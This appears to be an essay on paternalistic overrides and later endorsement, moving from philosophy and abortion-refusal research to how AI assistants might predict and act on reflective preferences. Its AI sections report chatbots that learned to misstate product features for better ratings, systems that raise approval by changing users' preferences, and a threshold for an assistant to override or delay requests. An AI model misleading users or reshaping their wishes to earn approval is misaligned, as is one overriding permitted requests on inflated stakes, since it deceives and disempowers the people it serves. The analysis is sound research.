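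Granulo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to attention. Before a rule takes effect, people think about what they will personally lose, and afterwards they think more about what society gains. People resisted a planned measure less when the researchers stressed its social benefits.

On Laurin's account, the later view is the distorted one. But if the prospect of change makes people exaggerate their losses, the distorted view could be the earlier objection. Suppose a new speed limit adds six minutes to a driver's commute. If she feared it would add half an hour and later thinks it adds five minutes, her view has become more accurate. If she later says it adds no time, she is understating her loss. Researchers could find out which is more common by comparing what people say about their losses with the actual losses.

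But as with the Scottish bar workers, approval based on benefits to society doesn't support a paternalistic override, even if people are right about those benefits.

### The symmetry test

The symmetry test compares people who were overridden with similar people who got their way, and it doesn't require knowing how anyone came to feel glad. If both groups are equally glad of what happened to them, their gladness can't show which treatment was better.

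Someone who refuses a treatment may later take a different view of overriding that refusal depending on whether the doctor overrode it or respected it. Nobody can observe both views in the same person. But if two comparable groups are treated differently, one overridden and the other respected, the share who endorse overriding in each group limits how many people could hold each combination of views.

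| Out of 100 people | 70% glad of the override, 70% glad of getting their way | 70% glad of the override, 40% glad of getting their way |
|---|---|---|
| Glad whichever happens | 40 to 70 | 10 to 40 |
| Glad only if overridden | 0 to 30 | 30 to 60 |
| Glad only if they get their way | 0 to 30 | 0 to 30 |
| Glad of neither | 0 to 30 | 0 to 30 |

Suppose that 70 of every 100 patients would later be glad if they were overridden, and 70 would later be glad if they got their way. The number who would be glad only if overridden then equals the number who would be glad only if they got their way, but that number could be anything from 0 to 30. A hospital that overrode 100 such patients and surveyed only them would find 70 satisfied and might count them all as successes, although perhaps nobody was better off, by their own later judgement, for having been overridden.

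When the rates are 70 and 40 per cent, at least 30 people would be glad of the override and not of getting their way, and they outnumber those with the opposite pattern by exactly 30. More generally, if *o* is the share who are glad of the override and *h* the share who are glad of getting their way, then

*o* − *h* = (share glad only if overridden) − (share glad only if they get their way).

This does support the override. But as many as 30 people might have been glad only if the doctor had left them alone, and we can't tell from the rates who they are.

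The comparison also removes the effect of rationalisation if rationalisation raises gladness equally in both groups, but it may not. People may rationalise most when they cannot escape a situation, which would inflate gladness more among those who were overridden. They may also defend their own choices, which would inflate it more among those who got their way. Such differences probably would not explain all of a 30-point gap between the groups, but they might explain all of a 5-point gap.

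The Turnaway Study, which recruited American women seeking abortions at 30 clinics between 2008 and 2010, comes close to a real example of an override. Some of the women had an abortion just before the clinic's time limit, and others arrived up to three weeks after it and were turned away. These refusals were not strictly overrides, because the clinics were applying legal and medical limits, not judging what was good for each woman. But they do show how people come to regard a refusal they did not want.

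Rocca, Kimport and colleagues (2015), in *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States*, followed 667 women who had abortions, some much earlier in pregnancy than others. At each follow-up over three years, about 95 per cent of those who answered said the abortion had been the right decision for them. UCSF (2020), the university that ran the study, reports that after five years 84 per cent had either positive feelings about the abortion or none.

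Students for Life (2021), an American group that opposes abortion, quotes figures from the study's book on the women whom clinics turned away. A week after being turned away, 65 per cent still wished they could have had the abortion. That share fell to 12 per cent after the birth and 4 per cent after five years.

Together, the 95 per cent and the 4 per cent suggest that most women came to accept whichever path their lives had taken. Neither figure shows which path was better for them, so neither can settle whether clinics should grant these requests or whether refusing them does women lasting harm. The two groups were also asked different questions, and a woman can stop wishing she had had an abortion without thinking that the clinic was right to refuse her. Only 37.5 per cent of eligible women agreed to take part, which makes the true rates less certain.

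Other outcomes are more informative here. The Turnaway Study found that being refused an abortion harmed women's finances and physical health, but not their long-term mental health. These findings don't settle the moral dispute about abortion, which is largely about the fetus, but they show that people can be content with a refusal that left them worse off in important ways.

### When the experience changes what people value

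Most of the fall in the share of women who still wished for an abortion had happened by the time of the birth, when many had a child to love. Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that gladness about such an outcome can be reasonable without being a reason to have acted as one did.

One of Harman's examples is a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can predict that if she has the baby, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. Yet she should wait, because she will be a better mother when she is older and her own life will go better. If she does wait, she will love a different child and be glad she had that one. Harman also denies that both choices are reasonable just because the girl would be glad of either.

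The girl mistakenly relies on a principle Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. According to this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be a worse judge by then, you should have it now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. The truth about a past event doesn't change, so someone who will know more tomorrow can treat her future self as an expert. But what you can reasonably want depends partly on whom you love, and the girl doesn't yet love a child who doesn't exist. Her later preference can be sincere, well informed and reasonable without showing what she should do now.

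Harman does not reject all such reasoning. If she works on a paper tonight instead of seeing a film, she will be glad tomorrow *because* working was the better choice, so her gladness is a good sign. She lists several things that would spoil the inference:

- the later gladness is unreasonable;
- it rests on misleading evidence;
- it comes from love for someone;
- it comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

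The climber who became a teacher falls under the last of these. A patient who recovers from mania and returns to her old plans does not, because she judges the override by values she held before the episode. This is another reason to give more weight to approval after recovery than to approval after a change of character.

Measuring how glad people are would not solve the problem. Harman describes a mother of four who is only just coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. If she has the child, she will be passionately glad and unable to bear the thought of the child not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible. She would therefore report more gladness after the decision she now knows would be wrong.

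Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, applies the argument to decisions that people make for somebody else. She retells a story about an old clown from the French Fratellini family, who fondly recalled on television that his father had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. Howard argues that the son's gratitude does not justify what the father did, because the injury left the son with fewer options and people often stop wanting what they can no longer have. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences*. If the father had not injured him, the son would have been glad of that too, and there would have been no such reason to distrust his gladness.

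Howard therefore proposes a stricter test. An intervention is justified if the person will reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted its absence. This is the symmetry test applied to a single person. In the example with rates of 70 and 40 per cent, at least 30 per cent of people would be glad of being overridden but not of getting their way. They pass Howard's test if they would also regret getting their way. If a person would be glad either way, Howard thinks we have to decide on other grounds.

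Howard disagrees with Harman about changes of character. Parents make a child take piano lessons partly in the hope that the child will come to love music, and Howard thinks that love can count in favour of the lessons. She also considers an objection from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined a psychiatrist using shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical beliefs. Rawls thought the patient's later endorsement was irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard replies that all our values have causes, and that what matters is whether the patient can now give independent reasons for hers. Howard thinks a patient who can explain what was wrong with her earlier refusal gives better evidence than one who only feels content after treatment.

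### Replies from nudge theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein faces the same difficulty with nudges. He and the economist Richard Thaler hold that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017), he imagines Mary, whose default is a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If her default had been an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have preferred that one. She had no view beforehand, and in each case the default leads her to approve of the plan she has.

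Sunstein accepts that the criterion doesn't determine which plan to choose, but he thinks it is still useful because it rules out any plan that Mary would dislike. To choose among the rest, he would study people's welfare directly or look at what informed people pick when there is no default. On this view, later regret counts against an intervention, but later gladness shows only that it is one of the acceptable options. Even regret may not be decisive, because Harman leaves open whether someone could reasonably regret a decision that was best for her, just as a mother can reasonably be glad of one that wasn't.

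Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the problem to *transformative experiences*, which change people's lives and what they value. They conclude that the criterion gives no single answer in these cases because people might be happy whichever option they chose. Measures of welfare might settle the matter, but it is unclear whether two such different lives can be compared on one scale.

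Another possibility is to ask people who have been through the experience. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others tell her. She also discusses the worry that parents are unreliable witnesses because they think of how glad they are that their own children exist. An interviewer could reduce this problem by asking parents about their sleep, money, friendships and mood instead of whether they are glad to have had children.

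One fix is to require the person's approval both before and after the intervention. This would stop a government from nudging a contented childless man into adopting merely because he would love the child once it arrived. A person whose choice is overridden always objects at the time, so the earlier approval would have to come from a calmer moment, as it does in a self-binding directive.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, argues that approval both before and after a choice is still not enough. He imagines a man who values life without a child at 120 and life as a parent at 128. If the man adopts, he will become gloomier about everything and value parenthood at 12 and life without the child at 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, and he would slightly regret staying childless. Adopting therefore passes even Howard's test, but it leaves him with a life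 he values at 12 when he could have had one he values at 120.

Pettigrew's solution is to average a person's values over time. If the man gives three quarters of the weight to his present self and a quarter to his future self, the two lives score as follows:

- parenthood: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99;
- staying childless: 120, since his values would not change.

So nobody should nudge him to adopt. This is an improvement because it counts how good each life seems to the person living it, not just which life he prefers.

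However, the method gives a worrying result for the contented childless man. Pettigrew supposes that he values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once he had a child. With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless, so the method would allow a government to nudge him into a life he doesn't want. Parenthood would still score higher if he gave his future self only a twentieth of the weight. The more an experience makes people value it, the easier it becomes to justify imposing it, which was the original objection to relying on later gladness. Pettigrew lets each person set the weights, within limits, but he accepts that they are hard for others to discover and that many people have never settled them.

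## How AI systems infer what a user would endorse on reflection

Researchers can ask an overridden person for a verdict afterwards, but an AI system has to predict that verdict before it acts. Take again the user who wants an AI agent to send her angry late-night resignation letter. To act on her reflective preference, the system has to get four things right:

- *The signal* is its evidence about her. This might include what she clicks on, how she rates its answers, goals she has stated (such as staying until her bonus arrives in March), and choices she has regretted.
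- *The model of the user* is what the system concludes from that evidence, for instance that she often takes back in the morning what she wrote at night.
- *The predicted later judgement* is what she will think of the system's action afterwards.
- *The action* is what the system then does, such as sending the letter, warning her or holding it until morning.

A click shows what caught a user's attention, and a rating shows how she felt when the conversation ended. Past regrets are the closest of these signals to later endorsement, but they can be badly one-sided. If the system has always done what she asked, its records may include several messages she wishes it had stopped, but no cases where she was furious that it had blocked one.

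### Why immediate ratings can reward bad advice

Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare two answers and pick the better one. The developers fit a *reward model* that gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict people's picks, and then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. In the usual formula, the chance that someone picks answer A over answer B is

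1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. An answer that scores 2 points higher should win about 88 per cent of the time. The formula treats an answer that is better the same as one that only looks better when people are choosing.

Immediate ratings can mislead when the value of an answer depends on what happens later. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, so a set with 8K is worth +1 to her and a set without it is worth −1. The chatbot has no information on whether a cheap set has 8K. If it says so, she might put the chance at 50 per cent, which gives the set an expected value of 0. If it tells her that the set has 8K, she might be 95 per cent sure, which raises the expected value to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. She will probably rate the second conversation higher, although the television is the same.

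Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this the *foresight value*, because it depends on what the user believes after talking to the chatbot. To test the effect of rewarding it, they trained small language models as shopping assistants, with another language model playing the customer. They scored the real value of each choice as −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For one model trained on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the real value of the customers' choices averaged −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

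### Hindsight simulation

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to show the evaluator what happens next before asking for a rating. The procedure has five steps:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement consults the chatbots of two shops. Each shop offers three products, and only the chatbot can see their features.
2. After each conversation, the customer buys a product or leaves.
3. A *world model*, here a language model that predicts consequences, works out how the purchase turned out. The customer might learn that the television doesn't have 8K after all.
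4. The customer then says which shop gave better service.
5. The developers train the chatbot on 10,000 such comparisons.

Ordinary RLHF skips the third step. The developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's instructions, so describing the product too favourably earns the chatbot no extra reward. The world model can still be wrong, but the chatbot can't bias it in its own favour. With this training, the average value of customers' choices rose from −0.71 to 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the researchers used a much weaker world model.

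They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots about the products and decided whether to buy. All participants rated the service before and after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
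|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no real difference between the chatbots, even though users of the one trained on immediate feedback would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

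The study used only 10 shopping scenarios, and participants judged purchases against a requirement the researchers had given them. They changed their ratings because they learned a fact, and neither chatbot overrode anyone. The experiment is good evidence that hindsight makes a chatbot's *information* more honest, but it doesn't show that a system can use hindsight to learn when to refuse a request.

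Training relied on simulated customers, so it also matters whether they judge as people do. In a separate check, the model's preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people in all 10 scenarios tested. With so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be about 70 per cent, and comparing the model with the majority doesn't show how many people disagreed.

### What a simulated consequence leaves out

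A failure case reported by Liang and colleagues shows that a customer can be satisfied with bad advice even in hindsight. The customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which two models had, one at $950 and one at $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, and the customer bought it. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the chatbot's claim was also false. The simulated consequence covered only the dishwasher the customer bought, which did have adjustable racks, so the customer never learned that the cheaper model had them too. The researchers also tested a version in which the customer learns about all the products, but people seldom get such a full account of their alternatives.

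The simulation also does not capture how it feels to be overruled. A world model might correctly predict that the woman with the resignation letter will still want her job on Friday, but fail to predict that she will never trust the assistant again. A simulator that predicts only whether a decision turned out well would miss the lasting sense of coercion that many psychiatric patients reported.

Some consequences arrive after the simulation ends. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from omitting them shrinks as the simulation looks further ahead. If each day counts 1 per cent less than the day before, simulating 30 days leaves about 74 per cent of the worst-case error, and simulating a year leaves under 3 per cent. But the proof doesn't cover mistakes within the simulation, and a simulated year in someone's career will contain far more of those than a simulated television. If the world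 model wrongly assumes that nearly everyone who resigns in anger regrets it, training will teach the assistant to stall people who are right to leave.

Finally, in the theory, each person's preferences are fixed, so the simulated customer judges the purchase by the same preferences the customer had before buying. Liang and colleagues suggest tailoring the simulations to individual users, which would help with differences between people but not with changes in a user's values.

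### How well systems predict individuals

Users can misjudge their own preferences, so asking them, though the simplest way to learn about them, can mislead. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people pairs of email scenarios and asked which email they would rather have AI help them draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort of writing them, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. Effort had the strongest relationship with participants' choices and urgency had none overall, yet participants later ranked urgency as the most important of the four factors.

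| How the rule weighted the four features | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| By participants' stated rankings | 57.7% |
| All equally | 58.9% |
| By participants' actual choices | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues seem to overstate this when they call it a complete inversion of preferences, because participants ranked effort almost as high as urgency (2.18 against 2.06 on average, where 1 is most important). The best rule still got nearly four in ten choices wrong, and even that may overstate its accuracy, because its weights came from choices in the same experiment.

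The study also compares stated preferences with immediate choices rather than with later judgements. Someone who says urgent emails matter most but keeps asking for help with tedious ones might, on reflection, endorse either what she said or what she did. Her behaviour predicts what she will do next better than her stated preferences do, but a system meant to protect her from her impulses can't assume she approves of what she does.

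Language models predict a person's answers better when given much more information about that person, up to a point. A *digital twin* is a model that uses a person's earlier answers to predict how they would answer new questions. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes a large test set of 2,058 people's answers to 500 questions, 88 of which researchers hold back for the twin to predict. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that basic twins were 71.7 per cent accurate, which is about 88 per cent of the accuracy with which people's own earlier answers predict their later ones. This implies that people's own earlier answers are about 82 per cent accurate.

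Much of this accuracy may come from knowing what people in general are like. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with rich personal data scored 0.748 for accuracy, twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and random guessing scored 0.629. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes another project in which personal data helped more. On a social survey, models built from interviews predicted people's answers 83 per cent as accurately as people reproduced their own, compared with 74 per cent for models given only demographic facts. But the project's result was only 66 per cent for economic games, where people make decisions instead of stating opinions.

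*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual, because many models stay close to the population average. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people who write resignation letters at night would regret sending them. A system that predicts regret for everybody is right 80 per cent of the time, but its prediction is false for the 20 who meant it, and they are the people an override would wrong. Such a system attributes the majority's tastes to everyone, whereas people who restrict others tend to attribute their own tastes to them.

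Better descriptions of users may reduce the problem. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had models write a description of a user, simulate a conversation from it, compare the simulation with the real conversation and revise the description. Ten rounds raised the simulation's fidelity from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10, as judged by another model. The researchers call the comparison "hindsight feedback", but they don't ask the user anything.

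### Predicting what patients would want

Doctors need such predictions when a patient can no longer state her wishes. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, reports a test of models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The models predicted with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy whether someone would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, which was better than the person's own partner did. This is useful to families, though even the best model was wrong in about three cases in ten.

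In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well the language model GPT-4 could predict choices between donor kidneys. It was right 75.5 per cent of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80.0 per cent after seeing five. However, the patients were synthetic. Their choices came from a statistical model of real patients' answers, so the test excluded the kinds of inconsistency that the statistical model leaves out.

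Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If a patient has left evidence of what she wanted, doctors can read it themselves, in context. Otherwise, the predictor relies on patterns in the population, and its predictions only seem personal. The same problem applies to AI assistants. If a user once wrote "never let me send angry emails at night", prediction is largely unnecessary. However, there is often some evidence that is unclear, and a model might usefully combine a hundred weak hints that nobody would have time to read. GPT-4's improvement with more choices gives this reply some support.

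Almost none of this research tests later endorsement. Researchers usually compare predictions with people's answers to hypothetical scenarios, as in the 16 studies of 2,595 patients and their surrogates that *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains why better tests are difficult. There may be no record of what a patient wanted, she can't confirm it while incapacitated, and she may die without recovering. Even if she recovers, illness may have changed her preferences.

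These systems also try to recover what a patient wanted before she lost capacity, whereas an override relies on what a person will think after it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. Even a perfectly accurate record of a patient's present wishes could therefore fail to predict her later ones.

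Asking people about their wishes can also change those wishes. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them by working through five scenarios, and nine revised at least one preference. One drastically lowered two settings after a single scenario because they had concluded that resuscitation would be a burden. These participants may have just thought harder about what they wanted. But if conversation with a system can change what people want, a system scored on their approval may be able to raise its score by changing their wishes.

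### Raising the score by changing the user

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this incentive. A *reward function* scores each thing the system might do, and most training methods assume a person's reward function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change over time, partly in response to the system's actions.

In one of their examples, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown one at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates them at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and that the system shows him one a day for three days.

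| Whose judgement sets the score | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is each day | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

If each day is scored by Bob's view that day, converting him lowers the score by 100 at first and produces a net gain from the third day. If every day is scored by his final view, converting him produces a net gain immediately, because his original objection never counts. Carroll and colleagues say that scoring by final judgement gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. The crudest version of the "thank you" theory has the same flaw.

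Their example of Alice is closer to everyday use. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any requests for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order some. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than holding her to her plan. It orders the food and soothes her worries, and she ends up sincerely content. A survey would then record that she endorses the choice, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

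A system trained to maximize only the next click will serve clickbait. One trained on longer-term outcomes can learn that clickbait drives people away, but it also has time to increase its reward by changing people. Hindsight training has a similar weakness. Waiting for consequences removes the reward for misleading a shopper about a television, but an assistant could still persuade her that she never needed 8K. Liang and colleagues' simulated customers could not be persuaded of this because, unlike real customers, they had instructions that made the requirement absolute.

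Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to scoring by final judgement, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. But they also rate it before they see its consequences, so RLHF arguably has the drawbacks of both early and late judgement.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and find a serious weakness in each.

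| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | Can hold people to views they would outgrow |
| The one they would have formed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their views further |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves little for the system to do |
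| The person's right after each action, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait |
| One set of preferences that designers treat as correct | Designers have to decide which |
| Every version of the person must prefer the system to inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The last rule, which is the safest, allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come about would rate it at least as highly as having no system at all. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. Taken literally, the rule would also prohibit most overrides, because the person being overridden is one of the versions who must agree. Even Alice's assistant could not hold her to her own plan if, while craving a burger, she would rather have no assistant than one that refused her.

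Carroll and colleagues also point out that we can't tell from the numbers alone whether influence is wrong. If Bob were a patient who dreaded therapy but valued it once he had started, his scores could be the same, and many people would approve of the influence. To tell the cases apart, we need to know *how* he changed, for example whether he learned something true or recovered his judgement.

### Reflective endorsement as a constraint

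Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and try to set limits on how. In their framework, a system tries to improve its estimate of the user's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: it should not set her short-term wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: she should not be too dissatisfied with what happened when she looks back.
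- *Bounded influence*: it should not change her preferences too much or too fast.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

For reflective endorsement, let *τ* be everything that happens up to time *T*, and *θ<sub>T</sub>* the user's preferences at that time. The constraint is

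*D*(*τ*; *θ<sub>T</sub>*) ≤ *ε*,

where *D* measures how dissatisfied she is looking back, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. *D* is high if she thinks that some readily available alternative would have been better.

Making endorsement a constraint instead of a score weakens the system's incentive to make a user more grateful, because it gains nothing from doing so once her dissatisfaction is below the limit. But the constraint still uses her final preferences, which the system can change. After three days of conspiracy theories, for example, Bob is delighted with them, so the system easily meets the constraint.

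The constraint can create a new reason to influence people. Suppose the assistant estimates that the woman would be better off staying in her job. It could block her resignation for a month, but it predicts that her dissatisfaction would then be 30, above the limit of 10, so the override isn't allowed. If the assistant can spend that month persuading her that she never really wanted to leave, lowering her dissatisfaction to 8, the same override is allowed. Reflective endorsement alone therefore doesn't avoid the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe.

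Most of the protection has to come from the other constraints. Epistemic integrity would protect Bob, assuming the conspiracy theories are false. It would not protect Alice if her assistant told her nothing untrue and only encouraged her to care less about her health. In that case, she would have to rely on bounded influence, which compares her preferences with what they would have been under a *baseline*, such as minimal intervention by the system.

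Suppose Alice's concern for her health would have stayed at 8 out of 10 without the assistant, but falls to 7.5, 7, 6.5 and 6 over four weeks with it. The weekly gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. This total would exceed a limit of 4 but not a limit of 6. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open the limits, the baseline and the way to measure preferences. Their measure compares *average* preferences under the two policies. If preferences are simple numbers, a system equally likely to raise or lower Alice's concern by 3 points would count as having no influence on her.

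A tight limit would also block changes that people have good reason to want. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's preferences are already harmful, as in addiction. An assistant that helps a gambler lose interest in betting changes him a great deal, as does one that gets him interested in it. Designers couldn't distinguish these changes by size, so they would have to decide which changes count as improvements before setting the limit.

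## When an AI system should act against a request

An assistant that can predict fairly well which requests its user will regret still has to decide how sure it must be before acting on a prediction. That depends on what happens when the prediction is wrong.

### A threshold for overriding

Take the woman who asks her assistant late at night to send a resignation letter. If the assistant holds the letter back, let

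- *p* be the chance that she will later endorse this;
- *B* be what she gains if she does, such as keeping a job she likes;
- *C* be what she loses if she doesn't, such as a new job that depended on her giving notice that day;
- *A* be the cost of being overruled, which she pays either way.

*A* needs its own term because people can endorse an override and still mind it, like the psychiatric patients who came to think they had needed hospital but felt just as coerced. Compared with sending the letter, holding it back is worth on average

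*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *A*.

This is positive when *p*(*B* + *C*) is greater than *C* + *A*, so the assistant should override only if

*p* > (*C* + *A*) / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* = 10, *C* = 5 and *A* = 2, the threshold is 7/15, or about 0.47. It changes a lot when the stakes change.

| Situation | *B* | *C* | *A* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.47 |
| She has little to gain from waiting | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
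| The new job is her only chance to leave | 10 | 50 | 2 | 0.87 |
| She hates being overruled | 10 | 5 | 8 | 0.87 |
| The request could kill her | 100 | 5 | 2 | 0.07 |

If *A* is as large as *B*, no probability of endorsement is high enough to justify the override, because even a user who endorses it is no better off.

The last row shows how much the threshold depends on who estimates *B*. At a threshold of 0.07, an assistant may override people even if 93 out of 100 would never endorse being overridden. That could be right when someone asks how to take a lethal dose, but an assistant that exaggerates the stakes could use the same arithmetic to justify blocking almost any request.

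The formula also averages over different people. At a threshold of 0.47, if 47 of every 100 users are glad they were overridden, their gains make up for the losses of the other 53, but those 53 get nothing in return. If people have a right to make their own decisions, meeting the threshold is necessary but not enough to justify an override.

*p* must not include approval that the override itself produces. Suppose that 55 of every 100 users later say the assistant was right to hold their letters. That is above the threshold, and the formula gives an average gain of 1.25 per user. But suppose 25 of the 55 would have been just as glad if the letter had been sent, because they come to accept whatever happens. They gained nothing from the override, so *p* is 0.30 and the average result is a loss of 2.5. Even if those 25 lost nothing except the harm of being overruled, the average is still a loss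 of 1.25. Counting their approval would also let the assistant meet the threshold by blocking people and then persuading them that it was right.

### Rare regret and false alarms

People stand by most of what they ask for, so even a good detector of regret will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose that users will regret 2 per cent of their requests, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests,

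- users regret 200, and the detector flags 180 of them;
- users stand by 9,800, and the detector flags 490 of them.

Only 180 of the 670 alarms (27 per cent) are correct, well below the threshold of 0.47. With the same values for *B*, *C* and *A*, users would gain 1,800 points and lose 3,790 if the system overrode them on every alarm, so they would be better off without the detector.

Even the 27 per cent figure overstates later endorsement, because people can regret a request without endorsing an override. A man who wishes he had never sent a letter may still think the decision was his to make. If 70 per cent of the people who regret a request would have endorsed being stopped, people would later endorse only 126 of the 670 overrides (19 per cent).

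The company could improve the detector, but it would have to cut false alarms from 5 to about 2 per cent to reach the threshold. It may be easier to use the detector only where regret is common. If people regret 30 per cent of the messages they send to former partners after midnight, 89 per cent of the detector's alarms would be correct.

### Regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give some idea of how often regret is visible to an AI company. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that might *disempower* users by leaving them with false beliefs, replacing their value judgements with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values. A user's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured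 the potential for disempowerment, such as whether a user was handing over decisions that depend on personal values to the chatbot.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

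In 0.018 per cent of conversations, there were signs that users had actually acted against their values. Typically, they had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then told Claude that it had not sounded like them or that they should have trusted their own instincts. At that rate, about one in 310 of the example detector's alarms would be correct. The true rate must be higher, since most people who regret a message don't tell the chatbot. But even if it were 50 times higher, only 14 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

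Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

| Type of conversation | Share with a thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values | Well below average |

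Users thus tended to like these conversations at the time, but not once they had acted on them and seen the result. This fits the shopping experiment, in which satisfaction with the misleading chatbot fell once buyers learned what they had bought. The conversation data are weaker evidence than the experiment because they compare different conversations rather than the same users' ratings before and after. The researchers also identified many of the harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, so the low ratings in that group partly reflect how it was selected.

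The false beliefs are more worrying. Some users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and had ended relationships or confronted people because of them, yet most expressed no regret. Users' later judgments would not reveal the harm, because the beliefs that caused it also shape those judgments, so someone has to check the facts.

Ordinary training may not correct this. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and used a standard reward model to pick the best one. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering.

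### Asking, warning, delaying and refusing

An assistant that suspects a request is a mistake has options besides obeying or overriding it. These options differ in whether the user can undo them and whether she knows about them.

| Response to the letter | Can she reverse it? | Does she know? | Cost if she meant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether to send it tonight | Yes, by answering | Yes | A few seconds |
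| Warn that she will lose her March bonus | Yes, by going ahead | Yes | A few seconds and some irritation |
| Schedule it for 8 a.m. with a "send now" button | Yes, if she notices | Only if the assistant tells her | Small, unless she misses the button |
| Hold it until morning | No, but the delay ends by itself | Only if the assistant tells her | A missed deadline |
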